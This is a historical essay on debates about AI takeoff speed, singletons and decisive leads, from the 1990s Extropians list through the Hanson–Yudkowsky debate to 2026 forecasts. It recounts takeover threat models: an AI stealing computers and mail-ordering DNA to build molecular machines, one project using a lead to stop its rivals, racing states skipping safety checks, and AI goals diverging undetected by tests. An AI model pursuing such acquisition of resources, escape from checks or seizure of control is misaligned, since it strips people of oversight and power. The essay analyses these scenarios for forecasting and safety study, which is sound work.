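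Yudkowsky knew less about this stage than about the earlier ones. He told the list that he had only a good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology, and that Eric Drexler, who understood the molecular physics, had assured him that fast infrastructure was possible. When Yudkowsky listed a technology that could manufacture massive computing power "in a short time" among the usual assumptions behind a singularity, Hanson asked how short. Yudkowsky guessed that the singularity would come between an hour and a year after the first transhuman AI, but this estimate depended on nanotechnology.

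Bostrom gave a more explicit argument, which started with nanotechnology. He imagined that people had invented a general assembler, a machine that can build almost anything from molecules, and used it to scan brains, make uploads, and build computers to run the uploads. Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a human brain. An upload on such a computer would live through more than two thousand years in a day. The uploads would control a laboratory working at molecular speed, so they wouldn't have to wait for humans to test their designs. In less than 24 hours, they would build better computers, as well as machines to gather more raw materials.

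Bostrom wanted to avoid the question of whether anyone could write superintelligent software, and he succeeded, because uploads need only think like humans, very fast. Bryan Moss replied that chaos seems to play an important role in the brain and that computers are bad at simulating chaotic systems. This objection is weak, since an upload only has to think roughly as well as the original brain, not predict what that brain would have done next.

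Bostrom's argument does not answer More's, however. More had made an exception for a world in which nanotechnology came before superintelligence. Bostrom started from that world, so they hardly disagreed about it. They disagreed about a superintelligence that arrives first and has to invent nanotechnology using ordinary laboratories, suppliers and technicians. In his comment on Vinge, Bostrom wrote only that a superintelligence "should be able to quickly develop nanotechnology". He did not say how many experiments this would take or how long each would last.

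He was more specific about the opposite direction, in which an assembler would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than the brain. He guessed that with this hardware, researchers using neural networks or genetic algorithms might succeed within a few years. If the software proved too hard, they could fall back on uploading.

Bostrom expected slower change if nanotechnology arrived without superintelligence, and thought it would then take several years to change how most things were made. Vinge agreed that such nanotechnology would not cause a singularity, and thought progress would eventually level off as the tools and design problems became too complex. Sandberg added that people who could make powerful tiny devices might not know how to use them efficiently.

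Yudkowsky and McCluskey also disagreed about the order in which these technologies would arrive. Yudkowsky claimed that uploading needed nanotechnology so advanced that somebody would already have reduced the Earth to "a boiling puddle of goo". McCluskey replied that the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle had a fairly convincing sketch of how to upload people with almost nothing beyond the technology of 1998, and that the main thing missing was money.

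Nobody has yet built a general assembler or uploaded a person, but neural networks have improved greatly without either, using chips from ordinary factories. If superintelligence comes soon, it will probably come before fast infrastructure, which is the case More described.

Robots could eventually do much of the work that More assigned to slow humans. They can reduce the slow share of that work by being numerous and working around the clock. But they have to be manufactured first, they can't lift a box a million times faster than a person, and they don't make steel cool or cells divide any faster.

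### Weak links

Economists now study Hanson's bottlenecks as "weak links". *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that a related name, the O-ring model, refers to the defective gasket involved in the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, a complex product that failed because of one small part. A robot doing a job of ten tasks in a row shows the same effect on a small scale. If it gets each task right 96% of the time and nobody corrects its mistakes, it finishes the whole job only about two times in three.

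*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. The paper assumes that some bottleneck tasks are physical, but that alone doesn't guarantee that people will always have work. If computing power is limited, people may keep some jobs because machines are too expensive. If it grows without limit, people will keep working forever only if there is at least one essential physical task that machines can't take over at any cost. More's argument for a Surge didn't need such a strong condition, because a delay of twenty years would have been enough.

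Checking the work may be the remaining bottleneck. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the last 1% of essential human oversight would hold back a singularity even if AI did the other 99% of the work. Under Amdahl's law, that 1% would limit the speedup to a hundredfold. Growth could not become infinite, as in a mathematical singularity, but a century of work could still fit into a year, which is much faster than More expected.

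Slow work also takes a growing share of the economy's spending as everything else gets cheaper. In the example where 80% of the work goes a thousand times faster, the slow part grows from 20% of a project's time to 99.6%. Economists call the corresponding rise in spending Baumol's cost disease. It limits growth, but it also creates a huge reward for anyone who can automate the remaining slow work.

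The outcome therefore depends partly on how fast automation spreads to the remaining tasks, and recent models differ on this. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two of them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but the tasks people still do improve slowly and hold growth back. Davidson and colleagues find that growth could still become explosive if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a path between these. Automated production generates data, which helps firms automate more. Automation can be rapid at first, but it takes a long time to reach almost every task, and explosive growth comes only in the long run. On that path the early years would look like a Surge, and we couldn't tell from them whether an explosion was coming.

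### How quickly AI spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have revived much of More's case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as comparable to earlier general technologies such as electricity. They divide the spread of a technology into three stages, each with its own delays. As Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes them, training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to shape the result. They think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves.

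In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. She is right that a gradual start doesn't imply continuity. Electricity took decades to change factories, partly because people had to redesign them. An AI system that could do the redesigning would remove some of that delay. Systems that can't yet do this will spread at an ordinary pace, whether or not later ones do.

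Steps that AI doesn't speed up can limit progress even in software, which needs no factory. Suppose coding is a third of the work behind each release, and planning, testing and approval are the rest. If AI makes coding three times faster and changes nothing else, Amdahl's law gives only 29% more releases. Even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 50%. The gain would be larger if AI took over the planning and testing too.

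Figures for the whole economy are harder to interpret because spending on data centers counts toward output when firms build them, whether or not the machines inside later make anyone more productive. An AI boom could therefore begin like More's computer example, with heavy investment first and productivity gains later.

However, ordinary productivity growth would be weak evidence against a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen after an AI could improve itself without human help and had then built fast infrastructure, so he had no reason to expect unusual productivity figures before that. He had also told Hanson that he didn't "know or care about" rapid growth of the world economy, because he was predicting a superintelligence. Damien Sullivan made a similar point when he joked that humans might dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist noticed only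 a modest increase in GNP.

### Speed inside a laboratory

Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe occur between inventing a technology and getting other people to use it. An AI company that uses its own systems for research avoids many of them. It doesn't have to find customers or persuade a cautious profession to change its habits, and its researchers can start using a new model on the day it finishes training. Slow adoption by hospitals or law firms is therefore very weak evidence of how quickly AI can speed up AI research.

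The software example is more relevant, because much AI research consists of programming. A company whose researchers write code three times faster won't necessarily make discoveries three times faster. Training models also takes time. Suppose a company takes six months to produce each new model and spends two of those months on the final training run. Machines that did everything else instantly would triple the pace. To go faster still, the company would have to shorten the training run with better software or more chips. The chips come from factories in the slow economy outside the company.

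More's Surge is compatible with a hard takeoff in this setting. Intelligence could rise from human level to far beyond it within months inside a few data centers, while the construction industry kept building at its usual speed. It is harder to say how long that could last. More assumed that the superintelligence would have to buy cooperation from slower organizations, which seems right for anything that needs land, machinery or permits. But the superintelligence could plan around those organizations, design the equipment they lacked and tell them exactly what to build. An estimate of the delay would have to specify which experiments and machines a superintelligence would need before it had its first fast factory, and neither More nor Yudkowsky listed them.

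## One project ahead, or everyone together?

The speed of a takeoff inside a few data centers would affect who held power afterward. If machines took thirty years to go from human level to far beyond it, a company six months behind the leader would stay nearly level with it throughout. If they took one month, the leader would finish five months before its rival began, and could use that time to decide what the rival could do next.

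Some list members worried about their own fate if one project got ahead. In September 1998, one posted that they would not trust MIT or the nanotechnology company Zyvex "with my life". They wanted to be present when the first superintelligence was created, and proposed a cooperative "Singularity Club". Clemmensen had written in May that the first superintelligence would very likely be one person working with a computer. He thought it could improve its computer half so rapidly that there was no reason to assume a second would follow.

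### Growth against imitation

Sandberg's comment on Vinge's essay was mostly about this problem. He argued that if technology advances faster than it spreads, the leading groups get further ahead, and exponential growth makes the gaps grow exponentially too. Rich countries can pay for more scientists and engineers, who make them richer still. Researchers in many poor countries couldn't afford the important journals, and those journals seldom accepted their papers.

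But technology also spreads. In the 1980s Swedes called the cellular phone a "yuppie-nalle", or yuppie's teddy bear, because almost only the rich had one. By 1998 a sizeable part of the population did. Sandberg thought new products were spreading faster over time. Scientists publish their results, so latecomers can skip much of the expensive work. People who sell information still have it afterward, and a group that teaches its neighbors gets better customers and partners. But he worried that people with advanced knowledge might trade it mainly with one another.

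Sandberg asked whether these forces were strong enough to keep the differences finite. We can write his question as two equations, where L is the leader's technology and F is the follower's:

dL/dt = g·L

dF/dt = h·F + m·(L − F)

Here g and h are the rates at which each would grow alone, and m is the rate at which the follower closes the gap by imitation. The ratio L/F settles at

1 + (g − h)/m

Suppose the leader grows at 10% a year, the follower would manage 4% alone, and imitation closes the gap at 3% a year. The ratio of leader to follower settles at 3. If the leader's growth rate alone rises to 100%, the ratio settles at 33. If imitation also becomes ten times faster, it settles at only 4.2. Imitation keeps the ratio finite, but it can still be enormous if invention speeds up and imitation doesn't. Sandberg expected amplified intelligence to speed up both, and he didn't think it was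 obvious which effect would be larger.

### What would make a technology dominant?

Other people's scenarios often ended with a "dominant technology", which gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Sandberg set four conditions for this. First, no other technology can stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. Second, the owner must be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing the same technology or a competitor, and third, the owner must be able to detect such attempts. Fourth, the owner must be clearly willing to use the technology to dominate, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

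Sandberg's test case was the atomic bomb. The United States had it first but could not control its development worldwide. The nuclear powers eventually discouraged others from building it, but no single country came to dominate. He expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to go the same way, because there would be earlier research, prototypes and competing groups.

The atomic bomb is a less decisive example than it looks, because the United States never really tried to meet the fourth condition. In 1997, Finney argued that a preemptive attack on the Soviet Union during the American monopoly might have turned the United States into a feared tyrant. Bostrom replied that John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell had both favored such a strike. The case shows that a leader may choose not to use its lead, but it leaves open whether a leader who used it would succeed.

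### How small a group could do it?

Sandberg had another reason to doubt that a small group could get far ahead. As knowledge grows, people have to specialize, and a new project may need experts from many fields. A small group won't have them all, and hiring the ones it lacks would make it large. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

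In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) used the term "local singularity" for a scenario in which one small group suddenly grows big enough to take over everything. He grouped it with early space colonies and general-purpose nanofactories as futures in which people imagine an unrealistic degree of independence. This repeated his 1998 argument that the whole economy improves together. A richer world, for example, can spend more on chips as they get harder to design. When he expanded the post into a longer essay, he added that regions grew more slowly when isolated from one another.

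According to the essay, a local singularity would require an area of technology in which progress depends only on earlier progress in that area. A small group would have to be able to keep making those advances at will, and great progress in that area alone would have to be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

David Blenkinsop, another list member, compared a local singularity to a political coup. Hanson replied that people have feared coups since ancient times and are quick to suppress them, whereas believers in a local singularity think few people would notice the advance or be able to stop it. He found the fear of a local singularity hard to take seriously when it concerned a small laboratory or county. Yudkowsky mostly agreed about the size, expecting a sudden takeover to need at least a small country or a very large corporate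 laboratory, and more likely a large country. He thought a small laboratory might manage it only if AI could already do much of the design work when somebody built the first assembler. Hanson answered "Fair enough" and revised his essay.

Yudkowsky's exception is the important case now. If AI systems can do the work of specialists, a laboratory can get the experts it lacks by running more copies. Sandberg's minimum group would then be measured in computing power as well as people. In 2000, Chris Hibbert raised a separate doubt, telling Hanson that the essay paid too little attention to the assumption that somebody would reach the breakthrough far ahead of everyone else, even though people depend on one another for inventions too.

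### The singleton thesis

Bostrom thought one power would probably get far ahead of the others. In his comment on Vinge, he wrote that economic theory would help predict how several competing agents would behave after the singularity, but that he suspected there might not be several. He had argued the point at length in August 1997, in a thread about defenses against nanomachines that copy themselves out of control.

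Mark Grant answered him with imaginary messages to the Extropians list from 1937 and 1337, whose writers expected the first state with nuclear weapons and the first with gunpowder to rule the world. Grant argued that a balance of power soon develops when several groups can build the same weapon. Yudkowsky replied that nanotechnology could subdue an enemy within days, which gunpowder could not. He thought nuclear weapons could have done it, "but we didn't" use them that way.

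Carl Feynman thought that nobody could get from crude to advanced nanotechnology alone and in secret. He expected each stage to take thousands of person-years of work by good scientists and engineers, which the leader would have to pay for by selling products or threatening people. He pointed out that both are highly visible, and that other companies can make the same kind of product, as Ford's competitors do. Bostrom thought a leader could sell its products without revealing how it made them, or use early nanotechnology to build better computers for a secret military project. Sullivan suggested that trailing laboratories could pool their work and catch up. Bostrom answered that the leader could collaborate too, and would be the more attractive partner.

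Feynman then made the best argument for the followers, that they know roughly what works. Germany wasted vast efforts on rockets in the Second World War while its enemies worked on radar, codebreaking computers and the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union caught up quickly on the bomb, despite a devastated economy, because it knew where to put its effort. While a leader tries the next set of approaches that fail, everyone else can go directly to the point it had already reached. Bostrom agreed that this helps but, following Drexler, distinguished knowing what can be done from knowing how to do it.

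Bostrom's argument didn't depend entirely on speed. He thought that even if advanced nanotechnology developed slowly, one small step along the way might bring a huge military advantage. Feynman agreed that if superintelligence came first, nanotechnology would mature almost instantaneously once the molecular tools existed, so his case for the followers applied only to research at human speed.

They also disagreed about why anyone would want to conquer the world. Feynman argued that nanotechnology would make conquest cheaper but also less profitable, since a country that wanted resources could get them from the asteroid belt. Eric Watt Forste added that conquerors lose the use of the minds they conquer, which are worth more than land in a modern economy. Bostrom replied that a conqueror would gain half the universe and remove a rival that might attack later. After a week, Bostrom (1997), in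 *Goo prophylaxis*, listed points on which he thought the participants had nearly agreed. One was that a nanotechnology power without ethical motives would gain by eliminating its competition if it could, though most of the argument had been about whether it could.

In September 1998, during the discussion of Vinge's essay, Bostrom defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition and is limited only by physical nature and its own standards. His singleton thesis was that a permanent one would form in the "non-distant future". In November he explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that he meant something closer to global efficiency. Hanson had described colonists wasting the resources of space in a race to claim them, and a singleton would prevent such races. McCluskey suggested calling the idea "noncoercive world government" and hinted that the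 words didn't fit together. Bostrom replied that a singleton in charge of a world of uploads could make it physically impossible for them to harm or rob one another.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton more broadly, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world republic would count, and so might a moral code that everyone enforces. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. One route is a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology, which the leader uses to stop others from catching up. Another is gradual agreement that the world needs a way to prevent arms races. This claim is much easier to defend than the 1998 version because it has no deadline and doesn't require a hard takeoff. The rest of the dispute concerns only the first route.

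### What is a six-month lead worth?

In the 1997 thread, Bostrom also gave the main reason why a faster takeoff favors the leader. When design cycles get shorter, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in technology. If ability doubles every T months and the follower is D months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(D/T)

If ability doubles every two years, a group with a six-month lead is 2^0.25, or 1.19, times as capable as the group behind it. If ability doubles every month, it is 2^6, or 64, times as capable. The larger gap doesn't require a special breakthrough, because both groups follow the same curve, six months apart.

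The result depends on whether D stays fixed, and Sandberg's argument suggests it might not. Better machines can help a follower read papers, take apart products and repeat experiments. If imitation speeds up exactly as much as invention, a six-month lag shrinks to a week when the doubling time falls from two years to one month, and the leader is still only 1.19 times ahead. In the last column of the table, five months of the original lag shrink this way and one month stays fixed, perhaps because the follower has to wait for equipment.

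| Ability doubles every | Lead if the lag stays at six months | Lead if the whole lag shrinks | Lead if one month of it can't shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.19 times | 1.19 times | 1.19 times |
| Six months | 2 times | 1.19 times | 1.3 times |
| One month | 64 times | 1.19 times | 2.3 times |
| One week | 67 million times | 1.19 times | 23 times |

The delays that More expected to slow the leader can protect its lead if they slow the follower more. They can also work against the leader, because a year spent waiting for factories gives everyone else a year to catch up.

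A large lead may not last, either. If ability eventually reaches a ceiling, the follower reaches it too, a few months after the leader. To turn a temporary lead into permanent control, the leader has to act against the follower before it catches up, so Sandberg's conditions about detecting rivals and being willing to act apply here too.

### The last hours of an arms race

Vinge feared a race between two states to build a military superintellect, in which neither was clearly ahead. Each side would be convinced that whoever got there first would win for good, and they would spy on each other with ever better technology. The race would speed up until, in its final hours, both sides took very big risks.

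Even careful people might take such chances. Suppose each state has a 50% chance of being first if both check their machines properly. A state that skips the checks raises its chance to 90%, but its machine then has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Its chance of a safe victory is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so it skips the checks. If the other state does the same, each is back to a 50% chance of being first, but the 20% risk remains. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning requires only that both sides believe, rightly or wrongly, that the winner takes everything.

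The diffusion that Sandberg hoped would prevent domination can make this race worse. Good spies and quick imitators keep the two sides close, so neither can safely pause. Yudkowsky had similar fears about nanotechnology. He thought three or four powers with it might be about as stable as the nuclear powers, apart from the temptation to strike first. If more than a hundred had it, he wrote, "We'd be doomed." Bostrom preferred a dominant coalition that would admit anyone willing to cooperate and force the rest to give up their dangerous weapons. Such a coalition would remove the reason to race, but its members would have to form it before any of them thought it could win alone.

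### Leads between AI developers in 2026

So far AI has spread much as Sandberg and Hanson expected. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the frontier, and none has kept a large lead. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind the best public ones. Feynman's point about visible products has held up especially well. A company that sells access to a model shows competitors what is possible and lets them train their own models on its answers. This gives them some of the know-how that Bostrom thought a leader could keep to itself.

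AI developers also depend heavily on others. They buy chips that other companies design and manufacture, and they hire researchers who trained elsewhere. By Hanson's standard, a small group working on AI still cannot produce all the advances it needs.

Comparisons of public models can miss a lead. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than the ones they had released. Competitors can't buy access to an internal model or train on its answers, so they lose one of their main ways to imitate it. Since both companies have such models, this isn't evidence that either has a decisive lead, but it does mean outsiders would find it hard to tell if one did.

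Computing power is harder to copy than an idea. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in the United States. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, and Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad. But a gap in computing power would matter more once machines did the research, because more chips could then run more researchers. With λ at 0.5, a laboratory with 7% of its rival's computing power would progress at about a quarter of its rival's pace, even if it knew everything the rival knew.

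The record so far therefore supports Sandberg and Hanson about human-led research, but it doesn't test Bostrom's argument about what happens when research becomes much faster. If software takes six months to double in efficiency, a three-month lead puts the leader only 1.4 times ahead. If automated research cut the doubling time to eight days, the same lead would put it more than 2,000 times ahead. The follower could still begin its own acceleration three months later, unless the leader used those months to stop it. Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to whether one project could get this far ahead in their 2008 exchange, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

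## What the later takeoff debate took over

In February 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published an email exchange with Max More on his website. Its introduction described three kinds of singularity: a "wall" that nobody can see past, an event dominated by superintelligent AIs, and a gentler "surge" into a posthuman era. Sandberg had written of the Wall in the 1990s, and the Surge was More's own term from 1998, so some of the Extropians' categories reached Kurzweil's much larger audience directly. The two men had little reason to quarrel about speed, since neither was defending a transformation within a week. Kurzweil had argued a year earlier that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, but he expected it to follow a smooth curve.

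Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to that possibility in November 2008, on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared.

### Why "local" became the central word

The collection of posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published opens with UberTool, a company Hanson made up. UberTool owns tools that are each useful for improving the others. It keeps its best improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

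Hanson then gave the closest real case he knew. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically more productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the team fell short because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In 1998 he had said much the same about AI programs.

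Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier occasions when something really had taken over the world, which he identified as the first self-copying life and the human brain. He didn't count farming or industry. He answered that Engelbart's tools didn't feed back strongly enough into the minds improving them. This is a fair reply, because the team's experience shows that clever tools aren't enough while people do the inventing. It doesn't test a system that can do the inventing too.

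Hanson also listed what affects how far ahead the winner of a race finishes. The gap tends to be large if resources are unequal or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be small if competitors buy from one another, share standards or can't keep secrets. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly, he thought, because information leaked.

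He called the list "Friendliness Factors", and Yudkowsky objected that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been clearer, because a mind could be far more powerful than its rivals and still be harmless. Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list but based most of his case on one he added, "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement.

The debate centered on the word "local" because Hanson already accepted that growth could become extremely fast. In his growth-modes paper, he had forecast a world economy that doubles about every two weeks. But he denied that this growth would happen in one small part of the world while the rest stood still. Early in the debate, he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

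Toward the end, Hanson said he thought Yudkowsky was asking people to believe that one AI would grow from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. Hanson guessed that this would require about sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours. At the pace Hanson himself forecast, the whole economy would take about two and a half years to double sixty times.

Several of the old arguments came back almost unchanged. The collection includes Hanson's 1999 essay on autarky and a new defense of the Cyc project, *I Heart Cyc*. Yudkowsky had claimed in 1998 that self-improvement would be "either flat or sharp". Now he wrote that only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would let a system pass through the "soft takeoff keyhole". Both claims are wrong for the same reason, which is that ordinary exponential growth lies between flat and sharp.

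Other arguments were new, or at least much more developed. Hanson expected brain emulations, which the Extropians called uploads, to arrive before hand-coded AI, and Carl Shulman contributed a post on how emulations might themselves lead to a hard takeoff. Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether rival AI projects could share their improvements. Yudkowsky thought their designs would differ too much for one project to use another's parts. Hanson has been closer to the truth so far, since companies can train a model on answers from a competitor's model without knowing how that model works.

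### Curves and classes

Ten years after the discussion of Vinge's essay, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a model of self-improvement that the other accepted. In his 2013 paper on the "microeconomics" of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky tried to get one by having each side write down its curve of returns on investment. The paper is also the clearest documented link between the two periods. In it, Yudkowsky cites two of Hanson's 1998 papers, one on machine intelligence and one on growth modes. He sets the first aside as a different subject because nobody in Hanson's model is smarter than a human. He uses numbers from the second for a scenario he calls "intelligence combustion", in which the world economy's doubling time falls to between a month and a year.

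Yudkowsky calls the slowest scenario a "fizzle", in which an AI's gain is only the logarithm of the work it puts in. If a million units of work bring a gain of 6 (using base-10 logarithms), reinvesting those 6 units raises the gain to about 6.000003, and the process is effectively over. Vinge's half-joking Murphy's Counterpoint used the same logarithm, but Yudkowsky presents the idea as a common view of search problems in computer science, so he does not seem to have taken it from Vinge.

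In the "explosion" scenario, the AI first rewrites its software, or buys or steals more computers, so it doesn't have to wait for a chip factory. It then works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. The proteins form the first molecular machines, which build the fast infrastructure that Yudkowsky had assumed in 1998. More had objected that a superintelligence would need the help of slow organizations, but in this scenario it needs only a few, which already sell what it wants by mail order.

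That is a much better answer than Yudkowsky gave at the time, but it still depends on how many designs fail. A hundred consecutive failures at three days each would take ten months. The AI could order many designs at once, but only if it didn't need the result of one experiment to plan the next.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate its most widely read classification. He called a takeoff fast if machines go from human level to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days, moderate if they take months or years, and slow if they take decades or centuries. A three-month takeoff would therefore be moderate for Bostrom, although it falls within the usual range for a hard one. He thought a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive, and summed up its speed in one formula:

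rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does all the work itself, optimization power doubles whenever its intelligence does. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays the same. If recalcitrance also doubles whenever intelligence does, intelligence grows linearly, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

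Hanson had translated Yudkowsky's theory into a similar equation in September 1998, with an unknown function where Bostrom has a ratio. Bostrom's terms are easier to reason with, but he left the same number unmeasured. He also returned to his 1998 singleton thesis in the book, arguing that the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and could use it to form a singleton.

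### A yardstick from the world economy

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a definition of slow takeoff that doesn't require measuring intelligence. In his essay *Takeoff speeds*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

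Hanson's forecast falls almost exactly on this boundary. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson 2004) describes a transition as gradual as the industrial revolution, beginning from growth of 6% a year. Growth rises to about 6.5% in 2041, then to 8%, 14%, 50%, 150% and 500% in the following years, reaching the last rate in 2046. If growth is steady within each year, output first completes a four-year doubling about a week into January 2045 and a one-year doubling about six months later. The takeoff just qualifies as slow if the four-year doubling only has to end before the one-year doubling ends. If it has to end before the one-year doubling begins, then Hanson, the list's leading opponent of a sudden takeoff, was predicting a fast one.

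Christiano mainly argued that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an extremely capable one. Because many people are trying to build useful AI, he expected somebody to deploy the worse version, which would already change the world. Hanson had made a similar argument about investment in 1998, that competitors start on a project as soon as it pays an ordinary return.

Christiano also responded to the evolutionary evidence. Humans became vastly more powerful than chimpanzees in a short time, but evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build a technological civilization. AI developers are deliberately pursuing useful abilities, so he didn't expect them to leave such a large gain untouched until the last moment. This is a better reply than Hanson's in 1998, which compared the growth of populations. Christiano's argument is still weak in one respect, because developers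 can only pursue the gains they know how to look for.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated these questions in transcripts published in November 2021 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped found. Christiano expected AI to follow fairly smooth trends. Yudkowsky answered that people usually find the right smooth curve only afterward. He also doubted that AI would add much to world output before the end of the world, partly because regulation keeps new technology out of large industries. He had already dismissed output as a measure in 1998.

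Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to think of a bet because they expected similar things in the near term. They settled on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favor Yudkowsky's view of such progress by at least two to one. This is modest evidence about how predictable AI progress is on the way to human level, and it doesn't show how long AI would take to go beyond that level.

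### November 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on November 27. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil described the result as something like ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence too weak for high confidence and gave this outcome a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

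Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued in 1998 over the same feedback loop, in which AI improves itself. Forethought's estimate of the returns to software research supports Kokotajlo's case for a fast takeoff, though the estimate depends on what counts as research effort.

Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and more likely than not that progress would then accelerate a lot. If each had a 55% chance, the chance of both would be only 30%. To get above 50%, he has to include automation in 2028 or 2029 and be fairly confident about the acceleration. With an 80% chance of automation by 2029 and a 70% chance of acceleration after it, the total is 56%.

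Patel had expected a debate, but Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on a good deal. In 2023, Erdil put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. His median date for full automation is 2040. An earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, had presented him and Tamay Besiroglu as expecting AGI in another three decades. Both guests also made predictions that people can check in a year. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

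Christiano has moved much closer to the fast side, at least on when superintelligence will arrive. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. This doesn't necessarily contradict his 2018 view that takeoff would be slow, which requires the world economy to complete a four-year doubling before it first doubles in a single year. If the economy grew by 3% in the first year, it would have to grow by about 25% a year for the next three. That is possible if factories and permits hold back a superintelligence as More expected, but a slow takeoff is unlikely if they don't.

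Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, although he had long argued that models lack basic learning abilities they need to do whole jobs. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view now common among people who work on AI safety into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterward. Bostrom had also split Vinge's concept into three parts in 1998. Williams's list includes two of them but leaves out unpredictability, which had taken up more of the 1998 discussion than anything else.

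Max More observed that economists find an overnight transformation harder to imagine than computer scientists do, and this is still mostly true. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. But Hanson is now less unusual among economists. Anton Korinek, an economist who now leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automated AI research could set off a significant growth explosion within three years (Cole, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, 2026).

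In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) presents an idea close to More's Surge. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. There is no sign that he took the idea from More, and people who study how technologies spread tend to reach it independently.

### Where Hanson and Yudkowsky stand now

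Hanson's forecast has moved later, while other people's forecasts have become more urgent. In 1998 he expected a faster growth mode within about fifty years, and in 2004 within about seventy. When he restated his position in March 2023, in the Overcoming Bias post *AI risk again*, he expected it some time in the next few centuries. He thought the transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He pointed out that a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months.

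In the same post, Hanson called a single-venture "foom" logically possible but far from anything in human experience. He conceded that farming and industry may each have grown out of one underlying innovation, but noted that large parts of the world had sped up together. He argued that a foom would require one venture to keep its key innovation from everyone else, manage an enormous organization, and turn into an agent with its own goals. A disaster would also require those goals to diverge from the owners' without any test catching it. On a podcast, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance that a fast takeoff ends the world below 1%.

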